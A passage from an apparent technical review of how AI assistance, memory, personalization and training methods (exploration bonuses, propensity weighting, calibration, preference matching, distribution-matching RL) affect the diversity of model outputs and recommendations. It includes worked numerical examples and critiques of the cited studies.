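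The measured effect of AI on diversity can also depend on how many rounds of exchange a study covers. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through many rounds in networks of people, of AI, or of both. The AI-only network started with the most varied stories, but their diversity steadily declined. The mixed network started at about the same level as the human one and ended with the most varied stories.

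*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found about as many unique ideas in code written with a language model as in code written without one, but for algorithmic tasks the assisted solutions were significantly more alike. Participants also spent more time generating ideas when they worked without the model. The assisted code was better, so some of the similarity may come from people finding the same good solution.

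The experiments differ too much in task and design for a single figure to summarize the effect of AI assistance on diversity. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for testing only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. The experiments' most consistent finding is that convergence is more likely when a model supplies the content and people mostly accept it.

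Researchers know much less about whether the effect lasts after people stop using the tool. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people had access to GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for three more. On those three, they did worse and persisted less than 163 people who had worked alone throughout. The experiment did not measure variety, since a fraction problem has one right answer, but it does show that a brief period of assistance can affect later work. Padmakumar and He's finding that people's own contributions did not converge is more reassuring, but it covers only single writing sessions. To measure lasting homogenization, researchers would have to collect open-ended work from the same people before, during and after a longer period of use.

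### Personalized assistants

If part of the problem is that everyone shares one model, a developer could give each user a different one. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study this with a mathematical model of writing style. Each writer *i* has a preferred style *r*ᵢ, expressed as the frequencies of certain words or constructions, and the language model has a style *q*. If writers give the language model's style a weight λ, their own style settles at

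$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q$$

Suppose one writer prefers to use a phrase in 60% of suitable places and another in 20%, while the language model uses it in 50%. With λ = 0.5, the writers end up at 55% and 35%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. Retraining the shared model on the writers' texts would change both writers' rates but leave the gap at 20 points. If each writer has a model that learns only from that writer's text, the same update rules eventually restore the gap to 40 points.

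The last result assumes that a personalized model reproduces all of a person's habits in their usual proportions. An assistant that always picks the person's most likely choice would instead show only comedies to someone who watches comedies 60% of the time and documentaries 40%. People could then remain different from one another while each person's range narrowed, as happened in Spotify's podcast experiment.

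In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked for this trade-off in choices people might delegate to an AI agent. For each of 1,000 users in their first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a short profile based on their posts. The baseline was a random choice from the same pairs.

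In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for them. The personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the person's real ChatGPT history, so this study is a closer test of an assistant with memory than the first. The table gives the differences from the human baseline in standard deviations.

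| Study and measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: preference for less popular pages | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook: spread over topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook: variety in followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Catalogues: preference for less popular items | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Catalogues: spread over topics | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Catalogues: embedding distance between items | +0.29 | −0.18 |

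In the catalogue study, the generic agent strongly favored popular items, as a bestseller list would. The personalized agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves. Its choices for each person were less varied than the person's own on one measure of variety and about as varied on the other. The evidence that the personalized agent narrows each person's choices is therefore weaker than the evidence that personalization counteracts the preference for popular items.

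Matz and colleagues conclude that personalization helps people remain distinct from one another, but they measure distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items are. If an agent recommended the same obscure film to everyone, every user would score as distinctive. In the catalogue study, though, the generic agent had no information about individuals, so its lists presumably differed little between people, and personalization almost certainly increased the variety across users. Measuring the overlap between users' lists would show by how much.

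The design of the agent also matters. Agents chose more popular and less varied items when they picked one at a time instead of all at once, and when they used a person's choices in the same domain instead of the general summary. The changes in variety came from letting the agent choose, since when people chose for themselves, the variety of their choices did not differ significantly between random, generic and personalized orderings of the catalogue.

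### What memory does to one user's answers

An assistant can also use what it remembers about a user without being asked to personalize its answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemBubble* with 1,000 histories built from real chatbot conversations. Each history mixed a conversation that revealed a preference with unrelated ones. The researchers then asked an open-ended question on a related subject, where the preference was a possible answer but not a required one. For example, a user might have shown a preference for Python when writing cloud functions, and the question would ask for a programming language for a different kind of task.

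Researchers drew ten answers to each question from each of six models and had another language model group the answers that would be equally useful to the user. They compared five ways of storing and retrieving memories with two baselines, one where the model saw no history and one where it saw all of it.

Memory reduced the number of distinct answers by 25% on average and their entropy by 34%, compared with no history. All ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of questions with memory and 6% without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.67 distinct answers without a history and 2.16 with the memory system that narrowed answers most. Answers also matched the stored preference more often in the settings where diversity fell more.

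Showing models the whole history did not reduce variety on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 became clearly less varied and OpenAI's two models slightly less varied, but the other three models became more varied. The narrowing therefore seems to come mainly from selecting the relevant parts of the history. Even a simple system that only retrieved related conversations reduced the number of distinct answers by 17%. The losses generally shrank, but did not disappear, when the history contained more unrelated conversations.

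Users could not easily undo the effect. Telling the model to give diverse answers changed little. Rewording the question increased variety both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained, and raising the randomness of sampling did not close it either. Users can override some defaults by naming another view, but here they would first have to notice that a stored preference was shaping the answer.

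The size of the loss partly reflects the choice of questions. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that produced varied answers in a preliminary test without the preference, and every history contained a preference that could influence the answer. In everyday use, many questions are unrelated to anything in memory. Some of the narrowing may also be welcome, since a person who likes Python may be glad to get Python again.

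These figures describe repeated answers to one user, the term *H*(*Y* | *C*) in the formula above. Memory could reduce that term and still make answers more varied across users. Suppose that without memory everyone gets one of four answers with equal probability. With memory, each user always gets the one answer they prefer, and users' preferences are spread evenly over eight answers. Each user then gets one answer instead of four, but the group as a whole gets eight. If nearly all users had the same preference, memory would reduce variety both for each user and across the group. Each question in *MemBubble* came with only one user's history, so the experiment can't show which of these happens in practice.

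Some researchers favor personalization despite this risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalized models could trap people in filter bubbles, where they mostly see what confirms their views. It also cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The paper attributes this to training on aggregated preferences, but the increase alone can't establish the cause, since developers may also instruct a model to be cautious. It proposes limited personalization with explicit requirements for diversity, so that variety doesn't depend on personalization alone.

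## Exploration and correction for unequal exposure

Items that few people have seen can stay obscure because a recommender has little evidence about who would like them. Engineers can show items whose appeal is uncertain to learn who likes them, which is called exploration, or correct the logged data for how often the system showed each item. Researchers have adapted both methods to language model training, but the methods don't always serve the same purpose there as in recommenders.

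### Showing items in order to learn about them

The simplest way to explore is to reserve a few slots for new or rarely seen items, or to fill a few slots at random. Other methods concentrate on items whose appeal is still unclear. Suppose 1,000 people saw video A and 50 clicked on it, while 100 people saw video B and 4 clicked on it. A's click rate is 5% and B's is 4%, but B's figure is much less certain, and its true rate could easily be higher than A's.

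An upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each item's score, and the bonus shrinks as data on the item accumulate. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give a formula that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1 + b\,n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the system has shown the item, *a* sets the size of the bonus, and *b* sets how fast it shrinks. With *a* and *b* both at 0.1, A scores 6.0% and B scores 7.0%, so the system shows B. If B's click rate stays at 4%, A regains the lead once the system has shown B about 240 times.

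Thompson sampling instead draws a random score for each item from the range of values consistent with the data. In the example, B's draw would beat A's about 28% of the time. As data on B accumulate, its draws cluster around its true rate, and B wins less often unless that rate is higher than A's.

### What exploration gained in production

Exploration makes recommendations worse at first, because users see some items they like less, and its benefits come later. An ordinary experiment that compares two groups of users tends to miss these benefits. Both groups share one catalogue, so a video that exploration makes popular in one group soon becomes popular in the other.

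Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a Google short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own part of the catalogue. For one group, the system reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots after a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions after that.

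Over three months, about 50% more videos in the exploring group passed each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as modest successes. But the increase was about the same at every threshold, so it doesn't show that attention became more equal among successful videos.

The evidence that this made users happier is less direct. For four weeks, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users, and the resulting drop in satisfied daily users grew over time. They infer that a larger pool of discoverable videos would raise satisfaction. That is plausible, but adding new videos is not simply the reverse of removing existing ones.

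Another of their experiments tested whether exploration improves what the system learns. They trained one copy of the ranking model on logs from users whose recommendations used Thompson sampling, and another on logs from users whose recommendations did not. Both copies then served users without exploration. The copy trained on exploration data satisfied users more, and its lead grew over three months. Since both copies served users in the same way, the difference must come from the data.

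Thompson sampling had smaller effects when run live. Over six weeks, positive reactions to new videos rose by 1 to 3%, and the number of topics to which a user reacted positively rose by 1.25%.

At Pinterest, exploration bonuses were part of a larger effort to help new items. On one part of the site, the UCB bonus raised engagement with little-explored items by 3%, and a more refined version added another 5%. Better inputs to the ranking model, such as descriptions of an item's content, raised that engagement by 19%. This suggests that a platform can often reduce its uncertainty about an item before showing it to anyone. Gudmundsson and colleagues also report that the number of successful content providers nearly doubled in a year, but that comparison had no control group, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

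Exploration also assumes that users' tastes don't change while the system learns them. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a mathematical model in which every choice affects what the user will want next, so showing an item partly measures a taste and partly creates it. In this model, the platform can still learn by keeping the user's choices varied, provided that behavior under varied consumption is enough to predict behavior under less varied consumption.

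### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity weighting tries to get more out of a log that already exists. It divides each recorded outcome by the probability that the system would show that item to that user, which is called the propensity. If visitor *i* had a probability *p*ᵢ of seeing the item, and *c*ᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the estimated click rate over all *N* visitors is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{saw the item}} \frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

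A click from someone who had a 10% chance of seeing the item counts ten times, because it also stands in for nine similar visitors who didn't see it.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with a single slot, which shows either A or B. Everyone would click on A 30% of the time. Half the visitors are fans of B and would click on it 70% of the time, while the others would do so 10% of the time, so B's true average is 40%. The system shows B to 18% of its fans and 2% of the others, and shows A to everyone else. With no random variation in clicks, the log looks like this:

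| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 270 | 64 |
| Clicks per showing | 30% | 64% |
| Weighted estimate | 30% | 40% |

Counting clicks makes A look four times as popular as B. Dividing clicks by showings overcorrects, because the system showed B mainly to its fans. Weighting divides each click by the probability that the visitor was shown B, so the 63 clicks from fans count as 63/0.18 = 350 and the one click from another visitor counts as 1/0.02 = 50. The total is 400 clicks per 1,000 visitors, which is the true rate.

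The method's main weakness is noise, as the one click from outside the fan group shows. A second such click, by chance, would raise the estimate to 45%, and none would lower it to 35%. The noise grows as propensities fall. If 40% of people would click on an item and the system shows it to a random 10% of 1,000 visitors, the estimate has a standard error of 6 points. Showing the item to only 1% raises the standard error to 20 points. Engineers can cap the weights to limit this noise, but that brings back some of the bias against rarely shown items. In the earlier example, a cap of 20 would lower B's estimate to 37%.

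Weighting can't help if the propensity is zero. A strict top-*k* list never shows the items below its cutoff, so there are no clicks on them to weight. Random exploration fixes this by giving every item a known chance of appearing. Reweighting by Chaney and colleagues gave promising results in simulation. But Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that such corrections are not enough when a system badly underrates new items, because it then collects too little data on them.

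### Exploration in preference optimization

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In online DPO, the model writes new pairs during training, and people or another model judge them. The model explores a little because it samples its answers at random, but Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can be far too little. Their example has only two possible answers, and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO then has a substantial chance of falling well short of the optimum for ½*e*^(1/(8β)) rounds, with one judgment per round. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

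Their method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to DPO's loss:

$$L_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \gamma \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$$

The answers *ỹ*ᵢ come from the reference policy, and γ sets the strength of the new term. Because training minimizes the loss, the term lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical answers and leads the model to try others. Under certain assumptions, the number of judgments XPO needs no longer grows exponentially as β shrinks.

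Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using another model's judgments. XPO scored 29.4 and 27.2 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term. Repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains may be due to chance, and the benchmarks don't measure variety. Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that existing exploration bonuses often steer a model back towards answers the reference policy already favors, and they propose a bonus that corrects for this.

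XPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so even perfect exploration would not make its target more varied. With a small β, the optimal policy still gives the majority's favorite answer nearly every time. Exploration can help the model find an answer that raters like best but the reference policy rarely gives, but it does not help preserve an answer that most raters like slightly less.

### Exploring final answers to math problems

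A model can write many different solutions to a math problem, but they usually lead to only a few final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, even in large samples from their starting models. This makes it practical to count how often each answer has come up and give rare ones a bonus. One reason to do so is that, in their experiments, ordinary training reduced variety even on problems the model had not yet solved, apparently because the narrowing on solved problems carried over.

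Song and colleagues first tried a UCB bonus of 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the answer has appeared. The models solved more of the training problems but did not reliably do better on new ones. They suggest that the usual reason for UCB doesn't apply here. A click rate is noisy, so it takes many showings to estimate, but a wrong answer to a math problem is always wrong, so repeating it gives the model no new information. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus helped. An answer then gets a bonus the first three times it appears, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that.

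Trying many answers during training does not guarantee that a model will give varied answers when training ends, because it could give one rare answer throughout one batch and a different one throughout the next. Song and colleagues therefore also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the same batch. The table shows the average number of distinct final answers among eight samples.

| Training method | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
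|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| GRPO with UCB bonus minus 0.5 | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| GRPO with penalty for repeats | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The penalty increased variety only on unsolved problems, where every answer so far had been wrong. That helps a model that is still searching for the answer, and both methods generally made it more likely that at least one of several samples was correct. But each of these problems has only one correct final answer, so the extra variety consists of errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether exploration would produce more kinds of good stories or good advice.

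### Dividing the reward by the probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* changes the reward itself. In ordinary training, common answers appear in more samples and so have more influence on the updates. If *p* is an answer's probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward, the ratio between two answers changes over training time as

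$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The paper's conclusion that collapse is inevitable even among equally good answers is too strong. If every possible answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the formula predicts no drift. Collapse among equally good answers requires either worse answers alongside them or the sampling luck that Lochab and colleagues describe.

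The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's current probability, estimated from a group of samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give answer A and four give answer B, and both are correct and earn 1. A would normally receive three times as much total reward as B. With scaling, each A earns 16/12 = 1.33 and each B earns 16/4 = 4, so both answers receive 16 in total. Under idealized training, probabilities are stable once they are proportional to the original rewards:

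$$p_i^* = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

A model would reach the same distribution by imitating a data set in which each answer appeared in proportion to its reward. This target doesn't depend on the reference policy, although a developer can add a KL penalty to pull the model towards that policy.

The main language model test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. The table shows the share of all valid solutions that the trained models found.

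| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 10% | 61% |

The 44% comes from the best of 15 combinations of settings, and the worst reached 18%. In a test on designing drug molecules, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for an established method with the same budget.

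When correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, sampling answers in proportion to their reward makes every correct answer equally likely. Lochab and colleagues aim for the same distribution by penalizing uneven probabilities among correct answers. On math problems, this penalty increased the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%, with competitive accuracy on the first attempt.

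None of these experiments used human preferences, and the method would be hard to apply to them. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, because only the differences between them matter. Scores of 1.405 and 1 describe the same 60% majority as scores of 10.405 and 10, but sampling answers in proportion to their scores would give the preferred answer 58% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. Using *e*^*r* as the reward would solve this, giving 60% in both cases.

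The number of possible texts is a harder problem. If one good answer had a reward of 10 and 1,000 poor ones had a reward of 0.1 each, the good one would come up only 9% of the time. Long texts also almost never repeat word for word, so each would appear once in its group and receive the same scaling. A developer would first have to cluster answers by meaning.

Inverse probability scaling and propensity weighting both divide an outcome by its probability, but for different purposes. Propensity weighting gives a good estimate of an item's appeal because the average of the weighted outcomes doesn't depend on what the system happened to show. That average would be useless as a training objective, because all policies that give every answer a nonzero probability would score the same. Inverse probability scaling has an effect only because it treats the probability as fixed when computing each update.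 It changes the target distribution but doesn't correct errors in the reward.

Propensity weighting could in principle correct preference data too, because an answer's pooled score depends on which other answers raters compare it with. But any particular long answer is so improbable that the weights would vary enormously.

### Whether exploration transfers

People's reactions to an unfamiliar video give a platform new evidence about their tastes. In RLHF, a reward model scores the language model's unfamiliar answers, and those scores add no new evidence about what people prefer. Exploration can still find answers with higher scores, but it can also lead the language model to texts unlike any that raters have judged, where the reward model is least reliable. XPO's procedure allows for new human judgments in each round, but in the experiment an already trained model supplied the judgments instead.

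Asking people to judge the new answers would restore the parallel with recommenders. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used a form of Thompson sampling to choose which pairs of answers to send for judgment, and reached high performance with far fewer judgments. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both the reward model and the language model as judgments came in. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair a rater would prefer. The system then sent raters the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the tone of a sentence, it chose a pair with one "positive" and one "neutral" answer rather than a pair that said "positive" in different words.

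With fewer than 20,000 judgments, this method matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the models continuously rather than from the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues simulated the raters with a larger reward model, so the saving with real people could differ. They tested each trained model by always taking the most probable next token, which produces one answer per prompt, so the results don't show whether the models' answers became more varied.

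Whether new judgments increase variety should depend on why an answer scored low. Suppose a reward model scores an unusual answer 0.405 points below a common one because it has too little data, and new judgments show that people like both equally. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, correcting the scores would raise the unusual answer's share from 1.7% to 50%. But if the gap came from a real majority preference or a shared liking for familiar text, new judgments would only confirm it.

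When a recommender explores an item that only some users prefer, it can learn which users those are and show the item to them. Developers who collect new preference judgments on model outputs would get the same benefit only if they also recorded who made each judgment and let the model's answers depend on the user.

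## Calibration: matching a target mix

Exploration helps an item whose score is too low because the system lacks data on it. It does nothing for an interest that really is someone's second favorite, since a recommender that knows a viewer's tastes perfectly may still fill the whole page with the favorite. Calibration addresses this by making the proportions of what a system shows match a target mix. (The word can also refer to the accuracy of stated probabilities, which is a separate matter.)

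### How accuracy crowds out lesser interests

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) describes a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. The list of ten recommendations that best predicts what the viewer will watch contains only romances, whereas a list that matched the viewer's history would include three action films. A system that knows only the genre shares is right 70% of the time if it always guesses romance, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time if it guesses romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time.

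Information about individual films doesn't necessarily change this. Steck found that in MovieLens ratings, a genre's top film was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as its tenth. The viewer is 2.33 times as likely to play a romance as an action film, so even the tenth romance ranks above the top action film.

Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposes to leave the recommender's scores alone and choose the list differently. Let *p* be the genre shares in the viewer's history and *q* the shares in a list *I*. The method looks for the list that maximizes

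$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i \in I} s(i) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde q), \qquad \tilde q = 0.99\,q + 0.01\,p$$

The first term is the total score of the films and the second is the divergence between the two mixes. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the divergence. Blending a little of *p* into *q* keeps the divergence finite when a genre is missing from the list.

Checking every possible set of ten films would take too long, so the method adds one film at a time, always the one that raises the objective most. If the scores are the chances that the viewer plays each film, and λ is 0.5, the method adds the film with the highest score minus the divergence of the resulting list.

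| Step | Score of next romance | Score of next action film | Divergence if romance | Divergence if action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 1.134 | 2.865 | Romance |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 1.134 | 0.081 | Action |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.274 | Romance |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.081 | Romance |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.021 | Romance |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.002 | Action |

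At the fifth step, an action film would bring the mix slightly closer to the target, but the romance's higher score outweighs that gain. If the scores keep falling at about the same rate, the finished list has seven romances and three action films.

Steck tested the method on MovieLens data, leaving some of the films each user had watched out of the training data. Recall in the next table is the share of those films that appear in the list.

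| λ | Recall, 10 films | Divergence, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | Divergence, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

Moderate calibration hardly reduced recall, while strong calibration of a short list cut it by more than half. But recall only measures agreement with logged choices, so it would take a live experiment to find out whether viewers would have been happier with the calibrated list.

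Calibration also differs from diversity. If only two genres exist, the most diverse list is half romance and half action, which doesn't match what this viewer watches. But a calibrated list never includes a genre the viewer hasn't tried, so Steck suggests blending a small share of every genre into the target.

### Matching the raters' preferences

For language models, Xiao and colleagues propose preference-matching RLHF as a remedy for preference collapse. It replaces the KL penalty with the entropy of the policy, so that training maximizes

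$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The algebra that solved the RLHF objective also shows that this expression equals a constant minus KL(π‖π\*), where π\*(*y*) is proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)). The optimum is therefore π\*, which does not depend on the reference policy. In the earlier examples with a 60% majority, the rewards are 0.405 for A and 0 for B. Since exp(0.405) is 1.5 and exp(0) is 1, the trained model gives A and B in the ratio 60:40, whichever one it favored before. The objective is 0.896 for an even split, 0.916 for 60:40 and 0.405 for a model that always gives A.

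The first version failed on real text. The entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability, and nearly all possible texts are gibberish. OPT-1.3B, the smaller of the two models tested, stopped writing readable sentences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it was choosing among, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

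Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to texts that the reference policy considers reasonably likely, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. To test this version, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference. The divergence between the probabilities and the preference fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Across all the settings they tried, the best threshold for "reasonably likely" reduced the divergence by 13% to 41%.

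This is an improvement by the paper's own measure, but it doesn't show that the models gave more varied answers. In the same two comparisons, output entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and from 1.85 to 1.71, while the average answer more than doubled in length. The paper's measure also compares individual texts, not the shares of opinions.

Matching preferences between individual texts can produce the wrong mix of answers, even in theory. Suppose a model can recommend coffee in two ways and tea in three, and 60% of raters prefer any coffee answer to any tea answer. Each coffee answer is then 1.5 times as likely as each tea answer, so coffee gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 parts and tea gets 3 × 1 = 3 parts. The model recommends coffee half the time, not 60% of the time.

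The reward model's preferences can also differ from people's first choices. In an earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three answers A, C, B and 40% ranked them B, C, A. With Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all their comparisons, preference matching produces A 43% of the time, C 33% and B 25%. Matching first choices would instead produce A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never.

### Setting how often each perspective appears

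Dierking and colleagues avoid the problem with wordings by grouping answers by the perspective they express. A developer chooses a target *q*, which states how often each perspective should appear, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

Here *p*_π is the policy's own distribution over perspectives, and κ sets how strongly the target counts. The first two terms are ordinary RLHF. If *s* is the perspective of answer *y*, the optimum is

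$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y) \times \frac{p^*(s)}{p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)}$$

where *p*\* and *p*_RLHF are the shares of that perspective with and without the target. The fraction is the same for all answers that share a perspective, so their relative frequencies don't change. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce two answers from perspective A 60% and 30% of the time, and two from perspective B 8% and 2% of the time. To reach a 60:40 mix exactly, one multiplies the A answers by 2/3, which gives 40% and 20%, and the B answers by 4, which gives 32% and 8%. Any other change within a perspective would lower the RLHF objective without bringing the mix of perspectives closer to the target.

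Matching the target therefore keeps different perspectives represented, but it doesn't preserve the variety within each one. If RLHF has reduced all arguments for B to a single stock answer, the method makes that answer more common.

A finite κ produces a compromise. In the earlier example of a 60% majority, with an even reference policy, β = 0.1 and a target of 60:40, ordinary RLHF gives A 98.3% of the time. Adding the target with κ = 0.1 lowers this to 90%, and κ = 1 lowers it to 68%. With κ = 1, A's share stays below 69.2% however small β becomes.

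The practical version, stance-distribution matching, needs two more language models as judges. One classifies prompts by whether they touch on the chosen value, and the other rates each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between two opposing positions. Dierking and colleagues tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two runs. Each run rewarded one value and set a target mix for another.

| Value with a target | Divergence from target, before | Divergence from target, after | Rewarded side chosen on the other value |
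|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority or equal standing | 0.58 | 0.24 | From 43% to 97% |
| Individual autonomy or group loyalty | 1.12 | 0.67 | From 82% to 91% |

Answers moved towards the target on one value while the reward had nearly its full effect on the other. This result is promising, but it comes from two small runs and a comparison with the model before training, not with a model trained on the reward alone. The proof that the mix within each perspective survives also doesn't cover these runs, because the training pools answers across all relevant prompts to save samples. A model could meet the pooled target by always taking the individualist side on half of the questions and always the collectivist side on the other half. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that perspectives should appear in the right proportions across questions, not across repetitions of one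 question. With such a model, though, someone who asks only one of the questions would still never see the other side.

### Training on many people's answers

A developer can also skip the reward and train directly on varied answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks for this purpose, including surveys, individual people's ratings and random draws from known distributions. Each training example contains a description of a task followed by several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict the answers. If 60 of 100 people answered A and 40 answered B, the order doesn't reveal which answer comes next, so the model predicts best by giving A a probability of 60%. This method uses people's answers, whereas preference matching uses which of two answers they preferred.

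The researchers applied the method to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven data sets from sources not used in training. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the tuned models matched the target distribution better in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The average divergence from the target was 0.069 for the tuned models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the standard assistants built on the base models. In another test, they gave each model only a description of a task with many valid answers and drew 100 samples. The tuned models produced 37 distinct valid answers on average, compared with 6 for the base models and 12 for the assistants.

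Base models already match distributions fairly well, so the tuned models improve on them mainly by following a description without needing examples. The improvement over standard assistants is much larger, but the tuned models generally did worse than those assistants on ordinary tasks with one correct answer. They also often ignored requirements such as a length limit in everyday requests. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that matching distributions and handling ordinary requests may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

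Later methods bring a target distribution into reinforcement learning. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, start from the observation that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When they asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Their method samples a group of answers and rewards each one by

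$$2\,\big(q(x) - \hat p(x)\big)$$

where *q*(*x*) is the target share of that answer and *p̂*(*x*) is its share among the other samples in the group. Suppose the target is 60:40 and 12 of 16 samples are A. For each A, 11 of the other 15 samples are also A, so its reward is 2(0.6 − 0.733) = −0.27. Each B gets 2(0.4 − 0.2) = +0.40. Training makes B more common until the group matches the target on average.

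After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%, much closer to the target but still eight times too high. On kinds of distribution absent from training, a typical error was still 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, after subtracting the error expected from chance. The method also needs a finite list of possible answers and a known target. *MaD-RL* (2026) combines a similar signal with a reward for doing the task well, in tests such as solving math problems in a chosen mix of languages.

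### Where the target comes from

The viewer's own history is an obvious target for a recommender. It is imperfect, because tastes change and earlier recommendations influenced what the viewer watched, but it comes from the person who will see the list. A shared language model usually has no such record, so its target has to come from a population, a general rule or a developer's choice.

Setting a population target requires deciding whose opinions count. The mix of opinions can differ greatly between the raters behind a reward model, the citizens of a country, and all the users of an assistant. A good match can also be misleading. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the distribution of opinions that an Olmo model states with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia is the second-closest match, because opinion there is spread almost evenly over the possible answers. A model with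 no information about Mongolia would also score well if it spread its answers evenly.

Whether a population's shares are a sensible target depends on the question. In matters of taste, such as which film to watch, no answer is wrong, and the model should go by the taste of the person asking. The population's mix is at best a starting point until the model has more information about that person.

The case for a mix is stronger on contested values, because always giving the majority's view could influence many people in the same direction. But matching the population's shares is only one option. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold another, a proportional model gives the minority view in 10% of its answers, while a developer who wants to give each side a fair hearing might prefer an even split. Dierking and colleagues leave the target to the developer and call for research on how to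 choose it. Their method can enforce a target but doesn't show which one to choose, and a developer could also use it to make an unwelcome view rare.

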